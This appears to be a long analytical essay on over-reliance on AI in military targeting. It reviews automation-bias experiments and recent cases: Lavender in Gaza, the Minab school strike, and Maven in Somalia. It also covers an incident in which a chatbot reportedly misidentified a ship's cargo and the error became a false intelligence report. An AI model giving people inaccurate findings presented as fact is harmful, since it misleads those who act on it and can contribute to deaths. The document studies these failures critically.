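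The comparison with civilians also has weaknesses. The two surveys were three years apart, and in between chatbots became an everyday tool. The researchers answer that recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of AI, which is true, but people's willingness to take an AI's advice may have changed. The groups also differed in nationality, in sex (72 percent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 percent of the civilians) and in the share studying science or engineering. West Point selects its students before it trains them, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of training and selection.

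The experiment did not test for omission errors. Participants who got no advice moved straight to the next aircraft, so they had no chance to overlook something because the AI had not flagged it. Such errors are a large part of what can go wrong in targeting, such as failing to notice a clinic because no warning flagged it.

The advice was also wrong far more often than a command would tolerate from a real tool. A cadet who could see the aircraft's tail would have noticed the adviser contradicting what was in view several times in ten rounds. People watch a tool less closely when they have rarely seen it fail, so the cadets' low error rate may not carry over to a tool that has been right for weeks.

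### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians in the West Point comparison came from a much larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Horowitz and Kahn gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. They also scored each person's background in AI by combining factual knowledge, familiarity and practical experience.

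The hypothesis was that people with a slight background in AI would rely on it the most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of beginners to overrate their own competence. The results fit the hypothesis. With other factors held constant, the chance that people changed their answer after AI advice was 20 percent for those with the least AI background, peaked at 25 percent for those with a moderate background, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most.

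The evidence is too thin to justify telling commands to worry about officers who have just finished a short AI course. Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, so a person who rightly accepted a correction counts the same as one who was misled. Their results therefore show who is easy to persuade, but they would show over-reliance only if people with a middling level of AI expertise also gave in more often to wrong advice. The sample also included very few experts. Only 25 respondents got both knowledge questions fully right, and three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The statistical model also predicted very little about who would switch.

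The type of adviser had a more complicated effect than in the West Point sample. People switched their answers most often when the advice came from a human analyst with extensive testing and training. When the testing was unfinished, they were more willing to follow the AI than the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may regard even a partly tested algorithm as better than a partly trained analyst. If staff officers think the same way, labeling a system a "prototype" will make them less careful than its designers hope.

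In Horowitz and Kahn's later experiment at West Point, cadets scored far better in practice than civilians had and followed wrong advice less than half as often. These results weaken their earlier defense of using civilians, which was that there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform this task differently. Studies of the general public therefore probably overstate how often trained officers would make this particular error.

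### When people cannot check for themselves

The highest rates of deference come from an experiment that gave participants almost nothing to check the AI's advice against. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people at a university and 423 online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each. Every image was marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

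A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participant at random. It had introduced itself as fallible and stressed that the final choice was the participant's. The experimenters had also reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants chose again, then decided whether to fire a missile.

In the first experiment, participants reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those trials fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent. In the second, they reversed 67.3 percent of the time, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. The robot agreed in the other half of the trials, and participants then nearly always kept their answer, so the loss over the whole task was about half as large. The robot's appearance had little effect. Participants still reversed 65.1 percent of the time when a plain machine that only displayed text disagreed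 with them.

These rates are far higher than the average of 23 percent in Horowitz and Kahn's study, partly because the denominators differ again. Holbrook and colleagues divided by the trials in which the robot disagreed, while Horowitz and Kahn divided by all trials with advice. Advice contradicted people in about half of those trials, so 23 percent of all trials is about 46 percent of disagreements. The difficulty of Holbrook's task could explain the much smaller gap that remains. Participants who stuck to their answer had been about 66 percent confident in it, while those who reversed had been about 49 percent confident.

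People who could see the target behaved quite differently. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee played a gunner using a remote weapon to cover colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached with, for example, a rifle or a camera. They clicked to shoot if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of an AI vision system, which could be right or wrong, and others had none.

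The labels made no significant difference to the trainees' decisions, whether the labels were right or wrong. In one of the two sets of clips, the trainees were far less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. The correct decision with a camera was to hold fire, so they were shooting people who posed no threat, and accurate labels did not reliably stop them. A headquarters that guarded only against over-reliance would miss this failure to benefit from correct advice.

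With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Dobos and colleagues also warned the trainees that labels might be wrong, and they suggest that some may have ignored the labels as a result. The warning can't be the whole explanation, though, because Holbrook's robot also told people it could be wrong, and most still gave in to it. The main difference is probably that the trainees could watch the stranger's hands, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. The comparison can't prove this, because one group were trainee officers and the other were civilians. Horowitz and Kahn provide some support from within a single study, where people switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

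A commander who approves strikes is in some ways worse placed than the Australian gunners. The commander usually sees a file, a still image and a summary, all of which may have passed through the same software, but has more time than Holbrook's participants and can send someone to look again. If people give in to the AI because their own evidence is weak, commands should worry more about senior officers who see only an analyst's conclusion than about the analyst who watches live video.

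### Approving strikes in Israel

*Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) comes closer to real targeting than any of these studies. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

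*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises the results. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, and the difference was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky complains, with some justification, that the claim that officers approve AI targets without scrutiny is treated as fact because legal scholars have repeated it so often.

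The result is important because the participants were military personnel deciding whether to approve a strike. It is a reason not to assume that soldiers prefer an AI's recommendation to a colleague's. But a preference for human sources does not show that people trusted either source the right amount. Suppose 60 percent of the proposed strikes from each source were justified, and officers approved 80 percent of those that came from humans and 70 percent of those that came from the AI. They would have favored humans and still approved too many strikes from both. To find out whether officers over-relied on the AI, an experimenter has to include recommendations known to be wrong and count how many the officers approve.

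The same caution applies to the finding on explanations. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features, which show users more of the basis for a recommendation, reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Officers who had been too reluctant will make better decisions if the recommendations are good, but if they are bad, a persuasive explanation removes a hesitation that might have saved lives. The benefit of an explanation therefore depends on whether it makes bad recommendations easier to spot.

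Shereshevsky calls this a single study with clear limits and wants research on the conditions under which reliance rises or falls. Results so far differ on whether people prefer human or machine advice. The Israelis trusted humans more, the West Point cadets hardly distinguished between the two, and Horowitz and Kahn's respondents preferred the human only when both advisers had been extensively tested. Different stakes may explain some of this variation. A cadet who misjudged a drawing of a tail harmed no one, while the Israeli scenarios described harm to civilians. People may want advice from a person when they would be responsible for deaths.

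### What senior officers say they trust

The experiments above used cadets, trainees, civilians or a broad group of personnel. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55 years old, and the US military draws its generals and admirals from officers like them.

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, a method market researchers use to find out which product features matter to buyers. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the US Army uses in a large war. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions: the platform, the purpose, the precision, the degree of autonomy, civilian casualties, friendly lives saved, the contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other countries had adopted the technology. The officers rated their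 trust in the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a range from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, he could estimate how much each one raised or lowered trust on average.

Officers' trust depended strongly on precision, averaging 0.70 for AI with maximum precision, 0.62 for substantial and 0.59 for moderate. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) and for protection (0.66) than for strikes. Trust was also higher when humans kept some control over the AI and when it was regulated internationally. Lushenko argues that these results contradict the view that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. He cites a 2025 study in which senior British officers weighed largely similar considerations.

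The officers clearly trust some machines more than others, but the study measured their opinions and not their reliance. They did not receive advice, check it against evidence or decide anything. They also knew things that a commander never knows at the time of a decision, such as how precise the technology was and how many civilians it had killed. An officer can sincerely say that trust should depend on precision and still accept a bad recommendation because nothing on the screen shows that the system is imprecise that day.

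Skitka's students underrated their aid but still followed most of its wrong recommendations, which shows how far beliefs and behaviour can diverge. The same problem affects *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study that compared robot and human advisers in ethical military decisions. Participants often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none of those with a robot adviser described following it blindly. Some agreed with its advice but gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. They may have reached those reasons independently, or the advice may have prompted them. Researchers can't tell which from written comments and would need an answer recorded before the advice was given.

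### A commander with a staff

In the aircraft, drone and gunnery experiments, each person decided alone, within seconds or minutes, about one target at a time. None of these studies, including the Israeli and War College ones, tested a commander working with a staff. In a headquarters, an analyst accepts a detection, a targeting officer builds on it, a lawyer reads the file, and the commander sees what the others have approved. An individual error rate of 8 or 10 percent doesn't show how often a mistake would survive that process. Kahn and colleagues add that a command can over-rely on AI even if none of its members is biased, because standing procedures may call for more trust in the tool than its accuracy warrants. They suggest experiments with teams, and with sergeants and mid-career officers.

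*Human vs. Machine* (2024) used a war game to compare the actions chosen by language models and human players, but it did not test whether AI advice led the players into error. The players were national-security experts advising the US president in a fictional crisis with China. Over two moves, they recommended a response and set rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon.

A direct test would use real staffs in an exercise. The organisers would plant wrong recommendations among good ones, record each person's own judgement before showing the software's answer, and track each wrong recommendation until someone caught it or the commander approved it. They would give only some of the staffs an adviser, to learn whether advisers help.

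Such a test would have to be large. Suppose commanders approve 8 percent of planted errors without an adviser and 4 percent with one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the organisers would need about 550 planted errors in each group if the errors were independent. They would need more in practice, because errors that pass through the same staff are not independent. An exercise that plants 20 errors per staff would need well over 50 staffs, which is probably more than any army would spare.

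## What the wars in Gaza and Iran show

Military staffs have used AI tools in recent wars, and some of the recommendations were wrong, but these cases lack an experiment's controls. Nobody recorded what each officer thought before the software gave its answer, and the armies involved keep most of their records secret, so outsiders have to rely on leaks, anonymous officials and counts of the dead. Even so, these wars point to kinds of over-reliance that experiments on lone individuals could not have found, because these arise from a command's orders and the way it passes information along.

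### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described an AI system called Lavender in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call*. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and had used AI to choose people to attack. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Developers had trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and people scored higher the more they resembled those members. In the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

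An officer reviewed each name before a strike, often for about 20 seconds. According to Abraham's sources, the review was mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups' military wings had no women. This could catch a case where a militant's phone had passed to his wife, but not the other mistakes the officers described, such as mistaking a policeman, a militant's relative or a man who shared a militant's name for a militant.

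The army calculated the error rate of about 10 percent by checking a random sample of several hundred names. If the sample was 300, the true rate could plausibly have been from 7 to 13 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 of the 37,000 people. Abraham did not establish how many people on the list the army attacked, so these figures are not an estimate of how many it killed by mistake.

The rate also depended on the cut-off score that people chose for the target list, and Abraham's sources said the army moved it. When commanders wanted more targets, they accepted a broader definition of a Hamas operative, and the lists began to include civil defence workers and police officers. In the example below, the 37,000 names and the 10 percent are Abraham's figures, and the rest are invented.

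| | Names | Wrong names | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cut-off | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Looser cut-off | 37,000 | 3,700 | 10% |
| Names added by loosening it | 17,000 | 2,700 | 16% |

A commander who hears that the list is 90 percent accurate may not realise that the names added last are considerably more likely to be wrong. Checking the list at one cut-off also doesn't reliably show how accurate it is after someone changes the cut-off.

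Whether 90 percent is good enough depends on what the command does with the list. Suppose a share *p* of the names are right, that striking a militant brings a gain *G*, and that striking the wrong person does harm *H*. On average, acting on a name does more good than harm only if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or *H* / *G* < *p* / (1 − *p*).

For strikes to do more good than harm at 90 percent accuracy, the harm of a wrongful strike must be less than 9 times the gain from a correct one. For the names added by the looser cut-off, it must be less than about 5 times. A list like this could be adequate for deciding whose phone to monitor next, where a mistake does little harm. In Gaza the harm from a mistake was very large, because the army often struck people in their homes. The *New York Times* reported in December 2024, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, that an order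 from the first day of the war had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike on a militant. If the target was not a militant, those civilian deaths brought no military gain.

### When the rules tell people to rely on the machine

Abraham's account is often cited as an example of automation bias, and some of it fits. One officer told him he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. More importantly, about two weeks into the war, after the sample check, the army approved Lavender's lists for general use. From then on, the sources said, officers had to treat a nomination more or less as an order, and nobody required them to look at the raw intelligence or find out why the system had picked that person.

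This reliance comes from a command's rules, which require or allow staff to act on a tool's output without checking it, rather than from automation bias, which is a person's own tendency to trust the tool. Under an order like the one Abraham described, an officer who doubts the tool and one who trusts it would approve nearly the same names, because neither has the time or the files to check them.

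With access to the records, an investigator could distinguish the effect of the orders from that of individual judgement. If approvals jumped in the week the order changed, with the same officers on duty, the order was responsible. If some officers approved far more bad nominations than others under the same rules, and with the same time and files, individual judgement mattered too. The remedies also differ, since a course on automation bias may help an officer who has time to check but doesn't, but it's nearly useless to one whose orders allow only 20 seconds.

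The distinction also reconciles Abraham's account with an experiment by Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, in which Israeli military personnel were *less* willing to approve a strike when the information came from an AI system. Individual officers can distrust a machine while their army relies on it heavily. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against Abraham's account, which itself gives little reason to think Israeli officers are unusually gullible.

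The Israeli command may not have misjudged the tool, either. According to Abraham, it measured the tool's error rate at about 10 percent and went ahead. That looks more like a decision about how many wrongful deaths to accept than like misplaced trust. It still counts as over-reliance if 90 percent accuracy does not justify killing someone without a further check, but better information about the software would not have corrected it, because the command already knew the error rate.

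The Israeli military rejected the account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. This does not fully rebut the testimony, because a written rule requiring independent examination could coexist with a practice of approving targets in 20 seconds.

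The testimony is also limited because it comes from six anonymous officers, a small part of a large intelligence service, who may have seen its worst weeks. The *Guardian* published the same interviews at the same time, so its article is not separate confirmation. However, the officers described conduct that reflected badly on themselves, and their accounts agreed on the main points. The army probably approved many of Lavender's nominations with little scrutiny. The exact figures of 20 seconds and 10 percent are less certain, and they may not hold for every unit or for the whole war.

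### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States was responsible and that the strike was a war crime, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission also concluded that a US Tomahawk had been aimed at the school, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). If so, the missile hit its intended target, and the mistake must have been in how the school became a target.

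The death tolls differ partly because people counted different things. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, identified victims by name and reconstructed family trees to link children with parents who also died. It counted at least 157 dead and 95 wounded at the school and a pharmacy next door. The UN mission's minimum is similar, at 156 dead. The lower figures are for children only. *Families grieve in the ruins of an Iranian school* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) gives about 120, and a Bloomberg investigation from September gives at least 123. Several earlier totals were higher. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, gave 165, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives "over 170". The Airwars figure is probably the safest for the total because its researchers tied the count to individuals, though some victims may be missing from it.

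The basic error is fairly well established. According to Just Security, a preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible and that the cause was outdated intelligence. The building had once belonged to an Iranian naval facility. The Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva, citing Bloomberg, reported in June that an intelligence employee reviewing possible future targets had noted in 2019 that the building was now a school, but nobody updated the database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, likewise describes an analyst's missed note and systems that did not communicate with each other.

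A person therefore spotted the problem almost seven years before the strike. The note failed because it never reached the record that the people choosing targets relied on. More careful reviewers on 28 February might still have missed the problem unless they had looked beyond that record.

*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation published in the Business Standard, found that the school had been easy to see online for years. If analysts had spent five minutes checking public maps and websites for signs of civilian use at each of the roughly 1,000 first-day targets, the work would have taken about 83 hours, or one eight-hour shift for ten or eleven people. Some searches would have failed, because an analyst with only coordinates doesn't know what name to search for. But planners had built much of the target list before the war,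 so they could have made these checks over weeks instead of during the first night.

### Who or what failed at Minab?

People who agree that the record was out of date still disagree about what to blame. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, relies on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, who blame the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists ahead of a possible war. The 2019 note partly supports this, since the false entry was older than Maven's use in the campaign and would have been just as false on paper. However, Albergotti wrote less than three weeks after the strike, before the note became public, and the sources' account of how the entry became wrong doesn't explain why nobody caught it.

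Other officials gave software a larger share of the blame. Bloomberg's September investigation cited officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review who listed outdated satellite images, flawed intelligence, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary in a partisan newsletter, overstates this as an official verdict against AI. The officials named over-reliance as one cause among several, and the Pentagon had not released the review.

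Erfan also writes that the military used the AI system for work that used to take human analysts hours. The analysts presumably spent some of those hours comparing old records with new images. If staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, and took the lack of a warning to mean that the entry was current, they made an omission error. The error would have been easy to make, because a record from ten years ago can look as current on Maven's shared map as one from this morning.

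That would still leave open whether individual analysts were biased or the command had told them to work this way. An analyst who ignores a fresh image because the screen displays no warning is showing automation bias. But if the command had dropped the manual comparison because Maven was supposed to make it unnecessary, the analyst was following procedure, as in Abraham's account of Gaza. The Israeli command, however, had reportedly measured how often Lavender was wrong. A command that drops a check on the untested assumption that the software will do the job has a much weaker basis for its trust.

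In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) holds the Pentagon's leadership responsible. She thinks bad data probably caused the strike, but regards it as a predictable result of a poor process for choosing targets, made worse by cuts to civilian-harm staff. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Misidentification was therefore a known danger long before Maven, and a command could have planned for it. Her argument is less convincing where she presents the Vincennes disaster as automation bias, because the ship's computer had tracked the airliner correctly.

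CNN's reporting further supports her view. According to Sgourdou's (2026) account of it in HuffPost Greece, US military personnel ignored warnings that entries in the database were out of date. If a senior officer received such a warning and allowed strikes from the old entries anyway, it would be hard to blame the software, or even the analysts. But that depends on who received the warnings and whether they concerned this building or the database in general. A general warning is easy to ignore because almost every large database has some old entries.

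These explanations are mostly compatible. Bad data explains why the school was on the list, over-reliance may explain why nobody removed it, and the leadership decides how much checking a target gets. People decided how far to rely on the AI, so "humans, not AI" is a poor way to frame the dispute.

Maven may also have contributed to the strike on the school without making any mistake about the building. According to Klare, US officials told reporters that the Pentagon used the system to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, but this does not show that it nominated the school. It more likely contributed by speeding up the campaign. Planners who can strike 500 targets in a day will mostly choose well-known sites that analysts have studied recently, but if they can strike 1,000, they go further down the list, where more of the files may be old. Even if the files were equally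 reliable, doubling the number of strikes would double the number of mistaken strikes. If one entry in a thousand were as wrong as the school's, a campaign of 13,000 targets would include about 13 such strikes.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a similar view from former officials, who say the systems largely worked as programmed but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. This is a fair criticism of how leaders used the tools, but it concerns the whole campaign. It doesn't show that haste caused the strike on the school, because the outdated entry had already gone uncorrected for years.

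The Pentagon's inquiry could resolve much of this. Democracy Now! (2026) reported at the end of March that the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role. On 1 July AP (2026) noted that more than 120 days had passed without the Pentagon officially releasing the findings or directly accepting blame, and the review was still unreleased when Bloomberg described it in September. The most useful records would be logs showing who opened the file on the building, when they opened it, and what Maven displayed to them. These would show whether Maven proposed the target, ranked it or only carried an old entry forward. Without them, Minab is strong evidence that a command can strike a school because of an outdated record, but only moderate evidence that trust in AI was a reason.

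### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Forces began preparing to intercept the ship, but the report was false, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

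The US military came close to carrying out the boarding. In the CNN passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that military aircraft were in the air. Officials did not look more closely at the report until just before the operation, when they found that an analyst had produced it with the help of an AI chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. One source said that the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement, and China might have responded to a boarding only with a protest.

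The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The chatbot reportedly combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) to reach its conclusion. The analyst then used AI to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

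The second use may have been more dangerous. Readers of a standard report tend to assume that somebody has weighed the sources and considered other explanations. The format is a reasonable sign of quality as long as a trained person needs several hours to produce it, because that person will probably notice if the evidence is thin. Once software can produce the format in seconds, readers can no longer infer much from it about the work behind the report.

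The officers who prepared the boarding may therefore have had no chance to judge the AI, since people can calibrate their trust in a tool only if they know it was used. An officer who was deeply suspicious of AI would have been as vulnerable as an enthusiast. The preference for human sources that Shandler and colleagues found would not have helped either, because the report appeared to come from a human analyst.

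It is harder to judge whether the analyst over-relied on the chatbot, because CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear link, misread a technical term in the manifest, or drawn a reasonable conclusion from intercepted messages that were themselves misleading. In a newsletter post on the incident, Brittiney V (2026) calls the error a hallucination, meaning something a language model makes up, but CNN did not establish that. She also notes that CNN did not identify the chatbot, the ship or its owner.

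It is also unclear what the analyst asked and whether they checked the answer against the manifest. A question such as "Could any of this cargo be used in a nuclear programme?" is likely to get a yes, because many ordinary valves, pumps and metals could be. If "could" in the answer became "is" in the finished report, the mistake may have come from the rewriting. Comparing the chat record with the manifest would probably show where the mistake arose, but neither is public.

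CNN's account does not explain how the error was found, either. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a Special Operations Command analyst with finding it, but in the CNN text that Slashdot quotes, the analyst wrote the report and officials found the mistake. Perhaps a rule required someone to check the sources before US forces boarded a foreign ship, in which case the last safeguard worked, though uncomfortably late. But if the error was found only because someone happened to feel uneasy and asked a question, the next false report may get through.

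The stakes probably helped catch the mistake, because boarding a Chinese ship is rare and politically dangerous, which gave senior people a reason to ask where the information came from. A building in Minab, by contrast, was one of about 1,000 targets that day. This may suggest that a command catches mistakes more easily when they lead to an unusual operation than when they are part of a long target list, although two incidents can't establish a pattern.

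The public also learns of only some near misses. Journalists learned of this report because someone caught it and later talked. A false report that led only to a few extra hours of surveillance, or that nobody recognised as false, would probably never make the news. Schuler adds that, according to CNN, different parts of the military use different AI tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. It is therefore quite possible that the military itself does not know how many such reports are in circulation.

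### Early Maven in Somalia

Individual disasters can't show whether an AI tool makes strikes more or less harmful overall. In a study published by Airwars in November 2026, Shabibi tries to answer that question for Somalia, where the US was fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab. Maven arrived in December 2017 at the Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased afterwards.

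Advocates of military AI often promise that better detection will spare civilians. Somalia should have been a favourable place to show this, because developers had first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. The study gives fair reason to doubt that promise, but it is much weaker evidence that Maven caused more deaths, because the US had changed its rules for strikes in the same year.

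In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, the Obama administration's rules for counterterrorism strikes outside war zones had generally required commanders there to have near certainty that a strike would not kill civilians. The declaration lifted that requirement and gave commanders more freedom to attack. US Africa Command reported 35 air strikes in Somalia in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019.

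The increase in strikes alone could account for a large rise in deaths. If the average strike had harmed as many civilians in 2019 as in 2017, total harm would still have risen 80 percent. An increase in deaths per strike would be more informative, but the new rules could explain that too, since they allowed commanders to approve strikes they would previously have rejected as too risky for civilians.

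The timing offers a partial test. The rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so strikes between those dates took place under the looser rules but without the software. If harm per strike rose in spring 2017 and then stayed level, the rules are the more likely cause. If it rose again after December, Maven or something else that changed then becomes a more likely cause.

There were too few strikes to make this a strong test. If one strike in ten harmed civilians before Maven and two in ten afterwards, an analyst would need about 200 strikes in each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the doubling at the usual significance level. Africa Command reported only 145 strikes over the three years, and at most 35 of them could have fallen between the new rules and Maven's arrival. The same problem affects claims in Maven's favour, because a halving of civilian harm could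 also have gone unnoticed.

Maven's effect may also have depended on the looser rules. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars of the time. A tool that finds more vehicles and people on drone video gives commanders more chances to strike, and under permissive rules they will take more of them. Under strict rules, the same detections might have led to longer surveillance and fewer mistakes. Comparing harm before and after Maven's arrival cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the rules.

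To do better, a researcher would need to compare Maven-aided strikes with unaided strikes on similar targets under the same rules. Military secrecy prevented Shabibi from doing this.

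## What advisers may do, and what limits them

An adviser cannot stop a strike, so their influence depends on what they can tell the commander before the decision and how serious the consequences are for a commander who ignores them. It matters most that the adviser is present before the strike is approved, can see the underlying data, has enough time, has the right to record an objection or send it up the chain of command, and is protected from reprisal.

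Advisers who come in after a strike is approved can only study the damage, and sometimes they can't do even that. US forces bombed Yemen for 52 days in the spring of 2025. A defence official quoted in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) said the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre was "boxed out" when it tried to examine those strikes.

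An adviser without the underlying data has to rely on the staff's account, including its mistakes. The cargo described in the false report about the Chinese ship did not exist, but a lawyer who read the report would have seen an ordinary intelligence product and could have given sound legal advice based on it.

Time limits how carefully advisers can check targets. On the first day of the Iran war, there were about 1,000 targets. One adviser on a 12-hour shift would have had 43 seconds for each, and a team of ten dividing the targets would have had about seven minutes. Advisers don't need to look at every target, and they do some of their best work months earlier. But a rushed sign-off can be worse than none, because the commander will take it as proof that somebody checked the target.

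If nobody records objections, a commander can overrule them without consequence, and investigators cannot later tell whether anyone gave a warning. But if objections are recorded, an adviser who fears blame may object to everything. Suppose five of 100 proposed strikes are bad. An adviser who objects to eight strikes and catches four of the bad ones is right in half of those objections. An adviser who objects to 40 and catches all five is right in only one of every eight, and the commander will soon stop listening.

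Fear of reprisal is harder to detect, because advisers who are afraid to voice doubts are as silent as those who have none. ProPublica reports that Pete Hegseth, a month after taking over the Pentagon, fired the military's top uniformed lawyers, whom he has described as "roadblocks". The Pentagon also put Wes Bryant, a senior civilian-harm adviser, on leave after two newspapers published his criticism of staff cuts. Because he was speaking to the press rather than objecting to a strike, his case is weaker evidence about what happens inside a command. Still, both cases could easily make a junior lawyer afraid to object.

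### Article 82 and the lawyer's place

The lawyer is the only one of these advisers provided for in treaty law. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, obliges states to make legal advisers "available, when necessary, to advise military commanders at the appropriate level". The 1949 conventions had no similar provision. *Role of legal advisers in armed forces* (1978) credits Canadian experts with introducing the idea during preparatory talks between 1971 and 1973. The United States never ratified the protocol, but *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats the duty as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty.

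The words "when necessary" and "appropriate level" in Article 82 give states wide discretion. According to the ICRC, some states appoint lawyers at nearly every level of command, some only at larger headquarters and military academies, and some call them in as needed. A state could therefore claim to comply even if the cell that approves most of its targets has no lawyer. Article 82 also does not specify what data lawyers may see or how much time they get.

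The advice does not bind the commander because the article only requires states to make it available. The protocol places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC says legal advisers "do not replace military commanders", who keep their responsibility. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Legal Support to Joint Operations* (2018) also gives the lawyer a support role, though it calls legal advice "essential".

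It makes sense for the commander to have the final say, because a commander could otherwise use a lawyer's mistaken approval to escape blame. But this also lets a commander overrule a lawyer who is right. A commander who ignores a warning takes a risk, because they can no longer claim ignorance.

A military lawyer's freedom to object depends heavily on whom the lawyer answers to. The ICRC notes that some lawyers serve only under the officer they advise, while others also take general direction from the defence ministry's legal department. Lawyers with a link to the ministry can take objections there, and an angry commander will find it harder to end their careers. The link protects them much less if the minister is hostile to lawyers.

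### What a reasonable commander does with an AI output

The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test is whether a reasonable commander would have expected excessive harm, given the information reasonably available at the time. Because the rule concerns expectations, the outcome alone does not settle whether an attack was lawful. Commanders get some latitude because of the pressure they were under, but this does not excuse carelessness.

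A commander's reliance on a software estimate must itself be reasonable. The commander needs at least a rough idea of how accurate the tool is in those conditions and what it leaves out, and has to check its output where feasible. Suppose the tool estimates that two civilians are in a warehouse, the commander approves the strike, and there turn out to be thirty. The commander may have acted lawfully if the tool had done well with similar buildings, nothing contradicted the estimate, and the staff had no practical way to look again. The answer changes if the commander knew that the tool did badly in cities, or if a drone overhead could have watched the loading door for another hour.

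This gives advisers more influence than their formal position suggests. An AI specialist who tells the commander that the model mislabels trucks in snow has changed what the commander knows, and so what a reasonable commander would do next. The same standard also gives commanders a reason to prefer not to be told. The words "reasonably available" are meant to remove that incentive, since a commander should not benefit from excluding the specialist, but whether they do in practice depends on somebody investigating.

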